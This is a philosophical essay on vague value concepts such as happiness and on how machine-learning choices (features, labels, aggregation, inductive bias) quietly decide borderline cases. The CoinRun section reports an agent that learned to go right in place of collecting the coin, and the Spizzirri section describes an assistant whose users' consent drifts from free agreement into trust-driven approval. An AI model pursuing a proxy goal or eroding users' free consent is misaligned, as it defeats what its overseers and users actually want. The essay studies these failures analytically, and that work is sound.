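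One of her examples is Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no exact number of seconds seems to mark the limit. Suppose another community readily says it is permissible to look away for 50 seconds, while we readily say it isn't. If their word "permissible" refers to something slightly different from ours, then usage determines the boundary, and the anthropologist could help Cheryl after all. If it refers to the same thing, something other than usage must determine what it refers to. But then people couldn't remove the vagueness by agreeing to speak more precisely. Even people who knew everything, and whose language described the world perfectly, would find some lengths of time borderline.

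She reaches ontic vagueness by eliminating the alternatives and doesn't defend it directly. She accepts that readers who can't believe in it may prefer to give up moral realism or deny that morality is vague. Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, lists Bertrand Russell, Michael Dummett, Gareth Evans and David Lewis among those who argued that ontic vagueness isn't intelligible, although a growing minority has tried to make sense of it. Elizabeth Barnes and Williams offered one such theory, but *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects that it describes possible worlds as sets of sentences, so someone who locates all vagueness in language could accept everything in it.

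If Schoenfield is right, moral realists who accept that morality has borderline cases should expect some questions about value to stay open however much anyone learns. This contradicts the common assumption that a moral realist must think every new case has an answer. A realist could then hold the middle position about happiness too, on which the facts rule out statues being happy but leave it indeterminate whether the mind without lasting memory is happy.

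### Empty questions and options on a par

Derek Parfit called some questions empty, meaning that you could know all the relevant facts and still have no answer. If you know the position of every hair on a man's head and still can't say whether he is bald, you aren't missing any information, because "bald" and "not bald" are two ways of describing the same head.

In a passage from *On What Matters* (2011) that Williams quotes, Parfit denies that every man must be either bald or not bald, and suggests that some questions about what we ought to do may also have no answer. His denial departs from supervaluation, on which it is true that every man is either bald or not bald, wherever we draw the line.

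"Is this mind happy?" might be an empty question for someone who knows exactly what each of the mind's moments is like. But she may also have to decide whether to create a billion such minds, and she can't avoid that choice by refusing to use the word "happy", since she will either create them or not.

Ruth Chang explains hard choices differently. In the abstract of *Hard Choices* (2017), reproduced on PhilArchive, she argues that the options in typical cases are on a par, which means that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. On her view, the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance or incomparability.

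We can distinguish being equal from being on a par by improving one option slightly. Suppose you can give a bag of goods to an arts charity or to a charity for homeless people, and you can't say which would be better. If the two gifts were exactly equal, adding a penny to one would make it the better gift. But the penny doesn't seem to help you choose at all. It would help if you were merely uncertain which gift was better and the chances were exactly balanced, so that kind of uncertainty doesn't explain the difficulty either.

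Williams thinks indeterminacy can explain why adding a penny to one gift doesn't settle which gift is better. Suppose the gift to the homeless charity is worth 10, while the gift to the arts charity is worth 8 on one admissible way of comparing the two goods and 12 on another. A penny adds perhaps 0.01 to one of these numbers, so the two ways of comparing still give opposite rankings. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that the features Chang found in conflicts between values also appear in indeterminate cases that involve no such conflict.

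The two explanations still differ about what is true in this example. On Williams's, it is determinately true that one gift is better, but indeterminate which. On Chang's, neither gift is better. Two extensions of "happy" could be related in either way. Even if one were slightly simpler, that would not oblige us to adopt it, just as the penny does not oblige us to support the arts.

### Deciding without an answer

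Suppose a foundation can pay for one project, and only two extensions of "happy" are admissible. On E1, pleasant moments are enough for happiness, while E2 also requires memory to connect them. Project a creates a vast number of minds without lasting memory. Project b treats people who are already alive. Project c creates far fewer of these minds and spends the rest of the money on treatment. Each project's score is the good it does minus its cost.

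| Project | E1 | E2 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 6 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |

If the foundation adopts E1, it will choose a. If it wants the best worst case, it will choose b, and if it averages the extensions with equal weight, it will choose c. Three directors could agree on every fact and on which extensions are admissible and still vote for different projects.

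Averaging is a good way to deal with an unknown fact. If either E1 or E2 were true and we didn't know which, c would have the highest expected score when the probability of E1 was between about 43% and 69%. Repeatedly choosing bets like c at even odds would score 6 about half the time and −1 the rest, which is better in the long run than choosing a or b.

But if it is indeterminate whether the minds are happy, E1 doesn't turn out to be true half the time, however often the foundation repeats the project. Williams gives the example of a woman who remembers exactly what she said to her friend Mary at a party. She knows how ambiguous her words were and how drunk she was, but these facts leave it indeterminate whether she promised to vote for Mary. She has no further evidence to look for, and it would be odd for her to hope she will turn out not to have promised. Assigning a 50% probability to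 her having promised would imply that there is a fact she has yet to learn, when there is no such fact.

The average also depends on how we count extensions. We could divide E2 into two extensions that require different amounts of memory but give the same scores. If we then weight all three extensions equally, c's average falls to about 1.3 and b has the highest average, even though we have learned nothing new about the minds.

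Williams therefore develops a rule that permits an act if it is best on at least one admissible extension and forbids it otherwise, without averaging across extensions. The foundation may choose a, which is best on E1, or b, which is best on E2, but not c, which is best on neither.

Williams applies the same reasoning to a patient when it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive or dead. If the patient is alive, an expensive, excellent treatment is best, and if the patient is dead, no treatment is best. A cheap, mediocre treatment might be a sensible compromise if the doctors merely didn't know. But it isn't best on either extension, so Williams's theory rules it out. He set out to show how a rational person could act this way and what else would follow if she did, and he doesn't claim to have proved the theory right.

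A director could choose c because it never falls far short of the best project on any admissible extension. She can do this without treating the missing fact as an unknown one or thinking that either extension has a probability. Project c scores 4 less than the best project on E1 and 3 less on E2, while b falls 8 short on E1 and a falls 12 short on E2. She does have to assume that a point on E1 is worth as much as a point on E2, but so does someone who looks for the best worst case. Perhaps Williams would say that she is hedging against nothing. Still, she seems to be taking the concept's openness seriously, and it is hard to see why she must instead act as though one extension were correct.

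Another odd result of his theory is that the foundation may pick a or b arbitrarily, even at random, but may not toss a coin to decide. A coin toss has an expected score of 6 on E1 and −4 on E2, so it isn't the best option on either. Williams finds this difference "both intriguing and puzzling".

The rule also needs care when one option is clearly good enough. In Williams's example, you have promised a bower bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should surely bring the spoon, but if we permit anything that isn't determinately wrong, we permit the fork. Williams raises this as a problem for rival theories and argues that his own avoids it. Bales (2017) presents a counterexample to two existing accounts of when to choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate, and proposes two others. Whatever the right account is, the spoon example suggests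 that someone who has promised to make a being happy, and can create either a contented person or a mind without lasting memory at the same cost, has a reason to create the person.

### Sticking to an extension

If people may act on either extension, a series of permitted choices can lead to a result that is bad on both. In Williams's main example, a selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether he is Omega, the person who will come out. A broker offers to give Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha pays $100 now. Alpha may accept, because that is best if he is Omega. The broker then offers him $50 to cancel the deal. Alpha may accept this too, because it is best if he isn't Omega. He has then lost $50 and Omega gets nothing, which is bad for Alpha whether or not he is Omega.

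Williams's solution is that after acting on one extension, you should set aside any extension on which that act was a mistake. The foundation could choose a or b at first. But if it created the minds on the grounds that pleasant moments are enough for happiness, it couldn't switch them off a year later to save money and justify this by saying they had never been happy.

This gives early choices a lot of influence. Williams imagines 99 borderline colour patches, running from almost clearly red to almost clearly not red, with 100 places where the boundary of "red" could fall. Suppose the chance that a woman calls a patch red equals the share of boundaries consistent with her earlier answers that put it on the red side. If she sees patch 91 first, the chance is 9%, because nine of the 100 boundaries count it as red. But if she started at the red end and has called the first 90 patches red, only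 ten boundaries remain, and nine of them count patch 91 as red, so the chance is 90%.

Williams admits that people may not behave exactly this way. Once they call a patch "not red", for example, they often go back and relabel the few before it. But the model can explain some order effects without assuming that people are careless. If people meet a series of minds, each with a memory one second shorter than the last, they may call a mind happy that they would have rejected had they met it first, without being inconsistent at any point.

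In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and argues that rationality makes no basic demands on how a person's states and choices at different times fit together. On a view like hers, the foundation's earlier choice wouldn't by itself count against switching off the minds. One could still condemn switching them off for other reasons, such as the waste or the friendships the minds may have formed by then.

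Williams describes two ways to understand setting an extension aside. The foundation might act as though E1 were correct while still regarding the question as open. Or its directors might come to believe E1, though they know their choice was arbitrary. Williams is attracted to the second. For value concepts, the first seems safer, because directors who come to believe E1 might later cite their conviction as evidence of what happiness always was.

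### Do borderline cases matter less?

In his essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith gives two reasons why an arbitrary choice about whether a concept applies often matters little. If there is no answer about whether it applies, we may have less reason to care. Even if there is an answer, the features that make a case borderline may also remove much of what we value in ordinary cases.

His example is a self-replicating cellular automaton, a simple program whose patterns copy themselves across a grid. Someone who values life might wonder whether it is alive. But it has no feelings or plans, and a dog's feelings and plans may be most of what she cares about in the dog. Suppose she scores killing a dog at −100, and deleting the program at −0.1 if it is alive and 0 if it isn't. Her candidate extensions of "alive" differ on whether the program is alive, but they give deleting it nearly the same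 score, so she can delete it to free up disk space.

This works because the program lacks the features she values. A robot dog that felt joy would also be a borderline case of life, since it has no cells and doesn't grow, but cells and growth aren't why she cares about dogs. The number of copies can also matter. If the program is alive, deleting a trillion copies at −0.1 each would be as bad as killing a billion dogs.

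A harder test would be a laboratory animal that pulls away from heat and avoids the place where it was burned, but whose nervous system is so different from ours that nobody can say whether it suffers. There may be a fact about this that we don't know. If so, a 10% chance that the animal is in agony is serious, because any agony would be just as bad as if we were certain of it.

Or perhaps we know everything about its nervous system, and only some admissible extensions of "suffer" cover the state it is in. Then how bad the state is may depend on which feature of ordinary suffering is missing. If the animal has the sensation but doesn't mind it, the state may well be less bad, as Carlsmith suggests. If it minds intensely but can't remember the burn a moment later, the lack of memory makes the case borderline but doesn't obviously make the burn less bad. The animal is suffering as much as a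 person would on one extension and not at all on another. So the stakes may be as high as in any ordinary case, and in practice we often won't know whether we are missing a fact or there is no fact to find.

Carlsmith's other reason, that we should care less when there is no answer, fits colours better than morals. Schoenfield describes an apple that its breeder named Kidd's Orange Red because he couldn't decide on its colour. People don't worry about whether the apple is really red the way they worry about whether an act is permissible, even in what may be a borderline case. One could answer that they worry because they hope the case has an answer, and that they would stop if they were sure it didn't. That seems doubtful for Cheryl, who would still have to decide whether to have the abortion.

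In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty considers a human zygote developing in an artificial incubator. We give it a higher moral status than a cat at some stage, and Dougherty asks whether it acquires that status at an exact millisecond. The exact position of this boundary matters little, because the embryo is almost the same just before and just after it. But the decision whether to end the embryo's life while its status is indeterminate may matter a great deal.

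Carlsmith says only that borderline cases often have lower stakes, and he treats manipulation as a concept whose unclear cases could matter enormously. If it is wrong to torture an animal, it is also wrong to risk torturing one, and for high-stakes cases we might extend this rule to forbid anything that isn't determinately free of torture. Williams mentions this kind of rule without developing it. It would protect the laboratory animal, but it would also forbid a painless-looking experiment that could cure a terrible disease if even one admissible extension counted the animal's state as torture. A patient's life could then depend on whether we had counted that extension as admissible.

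## Does treating extrapolation as machine learning hide a value judgement?

Engineers who train a program on a value concept also have to decide which extensions count as correct, though they may not notice they are doing so. People label examples, the program searches for a rule that fits the labels, and the engineers then use that rule on new cases. If several rules fit, the choice among them may depend on a detail that nobody considered in moral terms.

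Suppose a company wants software to alert care home staff when a resident is unhappy. It films 10,000 conversations, and staff label the resident in each one as happy or unhappy. The residents they label happy are the ones who smile, and these are also the ones who talk with pleasure about the day before. Then a man moves in whose memory lasts about ten seconds. He smiles throughout his conversation but has nothing to say about yesterday. A rule based on smiles would classify him as happy and a rule based on talk about yesterday would classify him as unhappy, though both rules fit every label the staff gave.

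The company will settle his case somewhere in the process, even if nobody there ever discusses him.

| Choice | He probably counts as happy if | He probably counts as unhappy if |
|---|---|---|
| Features | the program sees silent video | the program reads transcripts |
| Inductive bias | it picks up patterns in faces more readily | it picks up patterns in speech more readily |
| Extra data | the company adds smiling people with amnesia, labelled happy | it adds people who smile out of politeness, labelled unhappy |
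| Instructions | staff answer "Is he enjoying himself?" | staff answer "Is his life going well?" |
| Aggregation | the company follows the majority of labellers | it follows any labeller who is worried |
| Cost of errors | it mainly wants to avoid false alarms | it mainly wants to avoid missing anyone |

An engineer could defend either option in any row, and a technical report would probably list most of these choices as settings. Someone who read that the program used silent video would have no reason to suspect that this affected the program's answer to whether a man with amnesia can be happy.

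### Fifty copies of one program

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit its data equally well. Some bias is unavoidable, because the films alone support no conclusion about the new resident. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a program trained on pictures of wolves in snow and foxes on grass. It might learn to tell white from green, the simplest difference between the two sets, and would then mistake a fox in snow for a wolf.

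A company could investigate a program's bias and decide whether it was acceptable if the bias were stable, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that it can change with the random numbers used in training. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only those numbers. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

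The copies also disagreed more about unusual scenes. A typical pair gave different answers for about a quarter of the standard photographs of certain objects, but for about half of the photographs of such objects in less familiar settings. Copies of a larger program, which had first learned from about 300 million images, disagreed less often but followed the same pattern.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many rules that do equally well on cases like those in the training data. They distinguish this from a process in which the wrong rule does best on the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a program came to rely on the ink. Another program trained the same way would probably have made the same mistake, because the marks did predict the diagnosis. When a process is underspecified,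 some of the programs it produces may have learned the rule that people wanted, but the usual test, on cases like those in the training data, can't show which.

Programs are much larger than they were in 2020, and their training data now often includes cases that were unusual then. That solves the problem for pixelated photographs, because people know what the originals showed and can supply the labels. But in the care home, two copies of a program could pass the same tests and still disagree about the man with amnesia because of a random number. Calling this a value judgement would be odd, since nobody made one, but staff would treat him as if somebody had.

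### Learning two rules instead of one

Training more copies and comparing them may not expose the choice, because the copies can all rely on the same easy feature. Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method, DivDis, that searches for different rules and then selects one. In their example, a program trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds. A single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert would show which rule people wanted.

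DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, and each head learns to match the labels on the training photographs. The engineers also supply unlabelled photographs from the new setting, and training pushes the heads' answers about these to be as close to statistically independent as possible. Lee and colleagues didn't simply reward disagreement, because one head could then reverse the other's answer every time while using the same feature. If cows and camels are equally common on grass and on sand, the animal rule and the background rule agree on half of the photographs, and you can't predict one rule's answer from the other's.

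A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the engineers keep the head that gets more of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though in some tests one was enough.

The main test of DivDis used training photographs in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land. The score was a program's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while a pair of independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Selecting the better network from such a pair raised that only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned a good rule. DivDis also did well at detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, with 90.4% accuracy against 86.7% for the next best method. It did less well on celebrity faces, scoring 55.0% on the worst group. A rival reached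 81.1%, but only when its designers could tune it using labels for the groups.

DivDis is an improvement because it makes a choice between rules visible, but it depends on earlier choices, such as which unlabelled data to supply. Lee and colleagues note that the unlabelled photographs indicate which differences between rules matter most to the people using the method. If the care home company supplies films of people with amnesia, the heads may disagree about memory. If it supplies films from another country, they may disagree about how people show pleasure, and the question about memory may never come up.

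An optional part of the method also keeps each head's proportion of "yes" answers near a figure that the engineers set in advance. If they expect the new cases to resemble the old ones, they can use the proportion in the training data. Suppose 60% of the residents in the original films were happy. The company would then be pushing both heads towards classifying about 60% of the people with amnesia as happy, before anyone had asked whether such people can be happy at all. Lee and colleagues found that the exact figure made little difference in their tests, but anyone could count the members of the categories they used.

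The final selection also works because somebody already knows the answer. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a vehicle, and zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Lee and colleagues could tell which head to keep by checking which part of the picture each head used, because they had decided that the vehicle mattered. If they had wanted a program that reads digits, they could have used the same pictures and heads, and the other head would have been the right one.

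### The coin and the right-hand wall

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to a program that acts. In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards. The researchers then placed the coin at random in 50,000 new levels.

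| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, varying its jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

After training for 200 million steps, the standard agent did barely better than one that moved blindly to the right. It seems to have learned to avoid hazards as it moved right, and to have collected coins only when they were in its path. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

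ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards. It compared what it found with the situations that had and hadn't earned rewards in training, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A person could then choose the right goal by comparing two pictures, one showing success at each. After that single choice, the agent practised on the new levels, using its own estimate of when it would have earned a reward. It would then turn back for a coin that the standard agent left behind.

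These results need some caution. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and one of his co-authors worked, owns the algorithm, and Armstrong and colleagues outline what it does without giving its steps. They compare it only with two simpler agents, neither of which had practised on the new levels. A person who picks between two pictures is also telling the agent what the reward is, although they present it as using no new reward information on those levels. Only the agent that averaged the two goals managed without such help. Averaging worked because the agent could often both get the coin and go right, but someone deciding whether to create a new kind of mind can't combine the two options.

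Armstrong and colleagues expect that an agent will eventually be able to choose the goal on its own. It would need a further assumption to do so, because both goals explain every reward it has received, much as many combinations of wants and mistakes explain everything a person does. It might reasonably assume, for instance, that people who put a shiny object in a game usually want players to collect it.

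CoinRun has a ground truth for scoring a learned rule as right or wrong because its designers wrote a reward for getting the coin. If they had meant to build a race and had added the coin as decoration, the same training levels would have worked equally well, and the standard agent would have succeeded. The concept of happiness had no such designer. Our parents and teachers taught us the word, but they had learned it from the same kinds of cases as we did.

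A company could take over the designers' role by announcing that a person with no memory of yesterday can be happy. Its test scores would then measure how well the program followed the announcement. If the company used a panel of labellers instead, the scores would measure how well the program predicted the panel's answers. Even if there is a fact for the company or the panel to get right, as moral realists hold, a test set can only record what someone believes that fact to be, so a score of 95% on new cases of happiness would still measure agreement with whoever wrote the answers.

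### Asking about facts and asking about rules

If the company relies on labellers, it has to decide what to ask them. Asking only about facts may seem more objective. Staff could record whether a resident smiles and talks about yesterday, and the company could then apply its own definition of happiness to the results.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether inferring a judgement from factual labels gives the same result as asking for it directly. They wrote four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they took 2,000 pictures or short texts and had 20 people label each item in each of two ways. One group reported which features were present without seeing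 the rule, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if it had any of them. The other group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then chose their reasons from the same features.

Each rule depends only on the features, so the two methods should agree, but the people who reported features produced more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for the dress code and the forum, but between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to say that the feature was present when they were judging a violation. For example, they were apparently less likely to see a dog as large when deciding whether it could live in the building than when describing it.

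Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The difference remained when they told the first group what setting the pictures were for. Asking whether something complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the judgement. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. Wrongly finding a violation could lead to a person losing their home, while wrongly describing a dog as large has no such consequence.

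The difference carried over to programs trained on the labels. Those trained on reported features were less accurate at predicting people's judgements about violations and found too many violations. Corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or throwing away at least half of the data would have reduced accuracy by about as much. For the forum comments, switching to labels about violations improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger program.

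Since the researchers scored every program against people's direct judgements, the programs trained on such judgements had an advantage. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this standard by saying that the aim is to automate the decisions people actually reach. They leave open whether it would be better to establish the facts first and then apply the rule. The experiment shows that anyone who builds such a program has to choose between two standards, and that a builder who asks people to "just label the facts" has chosen the stricter one. It doesn't show that the stricter programs were wrong about the dogs.

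It isn't even clear which description would give the man in the care home the benefit of the doubt, because a nurse who calls him happy respects the pleasure he shows, while one who calls him unhappy may get him more visitors.

### Combining the answers

Suppose ten members of staff watch his film, and six call him happy while four call him unhappy. If p is the chance that he is unhappy, M the cost of missing an unhappy resident and F the cost of a false alarm, then the company should send an alert when

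p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as requiring p to be greater than F/(M + F). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing someone is nine times worse, it is 0.1. Putting p at 0.4, because four of the ten called him unhappy, leads to an alert in the second case and none in the first.

The calculation is correct, but p may not be the probability that he is unhappy. If the four nurses noticed a wince that the others missed, 0.4 might be a reasonable estimate of that probability. But perhaps all ten saw the same things, and the four think that a happy life has to be coherent over time. In that case 0.4 measures how popular a view of happiness is among the staff, and hiring different nurses would change it even if he stayed the same.

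Systems that talk to people raise the same problem. A common way of training them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this settles real conflicts between people with incompatible values by combining their preferences into a single score, usually through averaging or majority vote. Voting is sometimes a fair way to settle a conflict, as in an election, but voters know that they are voting and can campaign. A labeller who prefers one answer to another may not know that she is helping to decide how a concept extends.

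*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes two situations that engineers often treat alike. In normative uncertainty, the system hasn't yet learned something about what people want. In normative indeterminacy, the people involved have no standard or agreement that would settle what the system should do. A probability suits the first situation, but using one in the second suggests that more data would help.

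Common ways of guiding AI systems have been connected to theories of vagueness. Systems that learn preferences from people's behaviour fit epistemicism, since their designers assume that an answer already exists. Campaigners who reject a system outright, as some have rejected facial recognition, tend to think values are too varied for any fixed scheme to capture. Engineers who adjust a system until it treats different groups equally are closer to the view that a concept's boundary is wherever a community agrees to put it, and is blurred where communities differ.

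The matches are loose. Williamson's epistemicism implies that nobody can find the exact boundary, so it offers little support for trying to learn it from behaviour. An engineer might also use preference learning just to build something customers like, without any view about boundaries. But Dobbe and colleagues are right that a design can commit its users to a view on whether there is anything to discover. They want developers to identify where no agreed standard exists and to give the people affected a way to object, including to how the problem is defined. The man's family could then challenge the company's idea of happiness as well as its verdict on him. The company would still have to decide what to do if his two daughters disagreed with each other.

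### Specifications that stop changing

Spizzirri thinks a value judgement enters even earlier, when designers assume that people's values can be written as a utility function. If value pluralists are right, no such function represents people's values, so choosing to use one is already a moral commitment. Spizzirri treats pluralism as better established than it is. A designer can avoid the assumption by keeping several separate goals, but still has to choose one action, and that choice gives some goals priority.

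Spizzirri also describes how a system can splinter the concepts its designers gave it. An assistant learns to get users' consent before it does anything important, and at first consent just means that they said yes. After months of friendly help, users trust it enough to approve things they would never have approved from a stranger. Nobody has lied or threatened, but "saying yes" and "agreeing freely" may now be different things. The original examples can't show which one the designers meant, because users did both in all of them.

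On this view, designers can specify values, but it is a mistake to fix the specification and then optimise for it. Retraining every month only replaces one fixed version with another. Spizzirri wants systems whose values, and the concepts they use to interpret those values, keep developing through contact with people. That could help with consent, since users who felt manipulated could say so and change how the system understood manipulation. But the users' sense of what is manipulative would also develop through contact with the system. If they stopped objecting, the designers would need a way to tell whether the system had improved or the users had got used to it. Spizzirri lists resistance to manipulation among the signs that such a system is working, and accepts that the arrangements for monitoring the system could also become fixed.

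### Teaching a system to extend values

Armstrong's 2026 research programme takes a more direct approach, aiming to build AI systems that explicitly extend human values to new situations. The system would first recognise when a situation differs from its training in a way that could change the value judgement. It would then work out which features and concepts are relevant. Finally, it would make a decision, then criticise and improve it, with human help where necessary.

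The earlier stages would be useful even if nobody completed the last one. A system that stops when it detects something new is safer than one that carries on, and a system that can identify which features matter can ask a sensible question. Armstrong adds that an AI assistant mostly needs to follow the ethics of its role, such as not defrauding anyone, obeying the law and asking when unsure, and that people agree about these norms far more than about moral theory. This seems right for an assistant that books flights, and such norms may cover much of what the care home software does.

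But each stage depends on some of the values that the programme is supposed to extend. Almost every situation is new in some way. The man with amnesia may also be the first resident to wear a purple jumper. A system that ignores the jumper but stops because of his amnesia already relies on a view about what could matter to happiness.

Armstrong accepts that observation can't supply a ground truth for values, but he hopes to test, and partly to prove, that a system extends human values at least as well as any human would. For such a test, somebody has to decide what counts as extending them well. The standard could be the judgements of thoughtful people, but if two of them disagree about the man with amnesia, the system can't match both. The test could still catch gross errors, such as a recommendation to sedate everyone until they smile.

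Part of Armstrong's case for the programme is the disputed claim that current language models lack what he calls strong generalisation, the ability to keep working sensibly in new situations without losing track of the goal. He tested this with the story in which Plato defines a human being as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He told a language model that Diogenes was gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model took the fellow to be human, but Armstrong says that people given only that description would probably have thought so too.

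One reader argued similarly that people in the room would have seen a chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Another thought that language models generalise worse than people, but that the gap is smaller than many believe. Armstrong replied that both sides can take the evidence as confirming their view. He also says that his programme would be more urgent if he were wrong. The dispute has limited bearing on the question about values, because a system that generalised perfectly about facts would know everything about the man's brain but still need a standard for happiness.

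### Is a documented choice still hidden?

People who build these systems can fairly say that every method of extending a concept has biases. Judges and doctors have them too, and moral philosophers give different answers when they meet the same cases in a different order. A program has an advantage, because researchers can show it the same case a thousand times with small changes and see which changes affect its answer, which would be impractical with a judge.

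A program can also apply one answer to many more cases than a person can. A colleague may notice if a nurse misjudges the man with amnesia. But if the company installs its software in 400 homes, every resident like him gets the same verdict, and staff may attribute it to the data.

Documentation helps with this only if it covers the right things. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the questions they asked labellers and state which uses the labels suit. That would let an outsider see that "Is he enjoying himself?" had become "Is he happy?" But even a complete list of settings may not show what they do. No reader could work out from the company's random seed, for example, whether people with amnesia count as happy. It would be more informative to publish the program's verdicts on cases where plausible rules give different answers, along with the name of whoever approved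 them. The program would still rely on a value judgement, but a relative could read "we count a resident as happy if he enjoys the present, even if he remembers nothing" and object to it.

This works only for disagreements that somebody has thought of. Engineers can reduce the risk by combining conservative and query-based learning, so that the system acts only when all its candidate rules agree and otherwise refers the case to a person. How often it does so depends on how many candidate rules it considers. Suppose k features always occurred together in training, each of k candidate rules follows a different one, and every combination of features is equally common among the new cases. The rules all agree only when every feature is present or every feature is absent, which happens in 2 out of 2ᵏ cases.

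| Features that have come apart | New cases on which every rule agrees |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

With ten candidates, the system would have to ask about nearly everything. Real features don't vary this freely, so a real system would ask less often, but its designers would still have to drop some candidates to make it usable. Choosing to drop the jumper and keep the memory would be the kind of judgement that the system was supposed to leave to people.

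Acting cautiously in the meantime also requires a view about which mistake is worse. If the software finds signs that the man is unhappy and can suggest an extra visit, it should, because a visit does no harm if he is content. But suppose it can only recommend a drug that would make him drowsy. A designer who worries more about leaving him miserable than about medicating him needlessly will want it to recommend the drug, and a designer with the opposite priority won't. Both could call their choice cautious. Even leaving him alone, which may look neutral, is the right policy only if he is happy enough as he is.

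### When asking reveals an answer

Asking people works best when they have a preference but haven't stated it. If the care home software reported residents as happy whenever they bared their teeth at the dentist, the manager would immediately say that this wasn't what she meant. Her answer would reveal an intention that the labels didn't convey.

She may have no such intention about the man with amnesia. In that case the wording of the question may determine her answer, as with the reminder about the blood pressure pills. She will probably say yes if the software asks whether someone who enjoys every moment can be happy, and may well say no if it asks about someone who can't remember his own children's visits. Either answer will decide how the software treats him and everyone like him.

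The company could look for signs of this by asking different managers the question in different words, and giving some of them a few days and a chance to meet him. If nearly all of them give the same answer and explain it by something they already cared about, they probably shared that view before they were asked. If their answers change with the wording, asking probably created the view. Like the studies that repeated moral questions, this test is about what people already thought, and can't show whether they were right.

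An answer that someone creates when asked still has value. Somebody has to decide how to care for the man, and a manager who has met him and thought about it will choose better than a random number would. But people should treat her answer as a decision, recording who made it and why, and letting others reopen it. In an ordinary set of training labels, "this isn't what I meant" and "I suppose he's happy" go in the same column, so the next program trained on that column will treat them alike and learn the manager's guess about one man as a fact about what happiness is.
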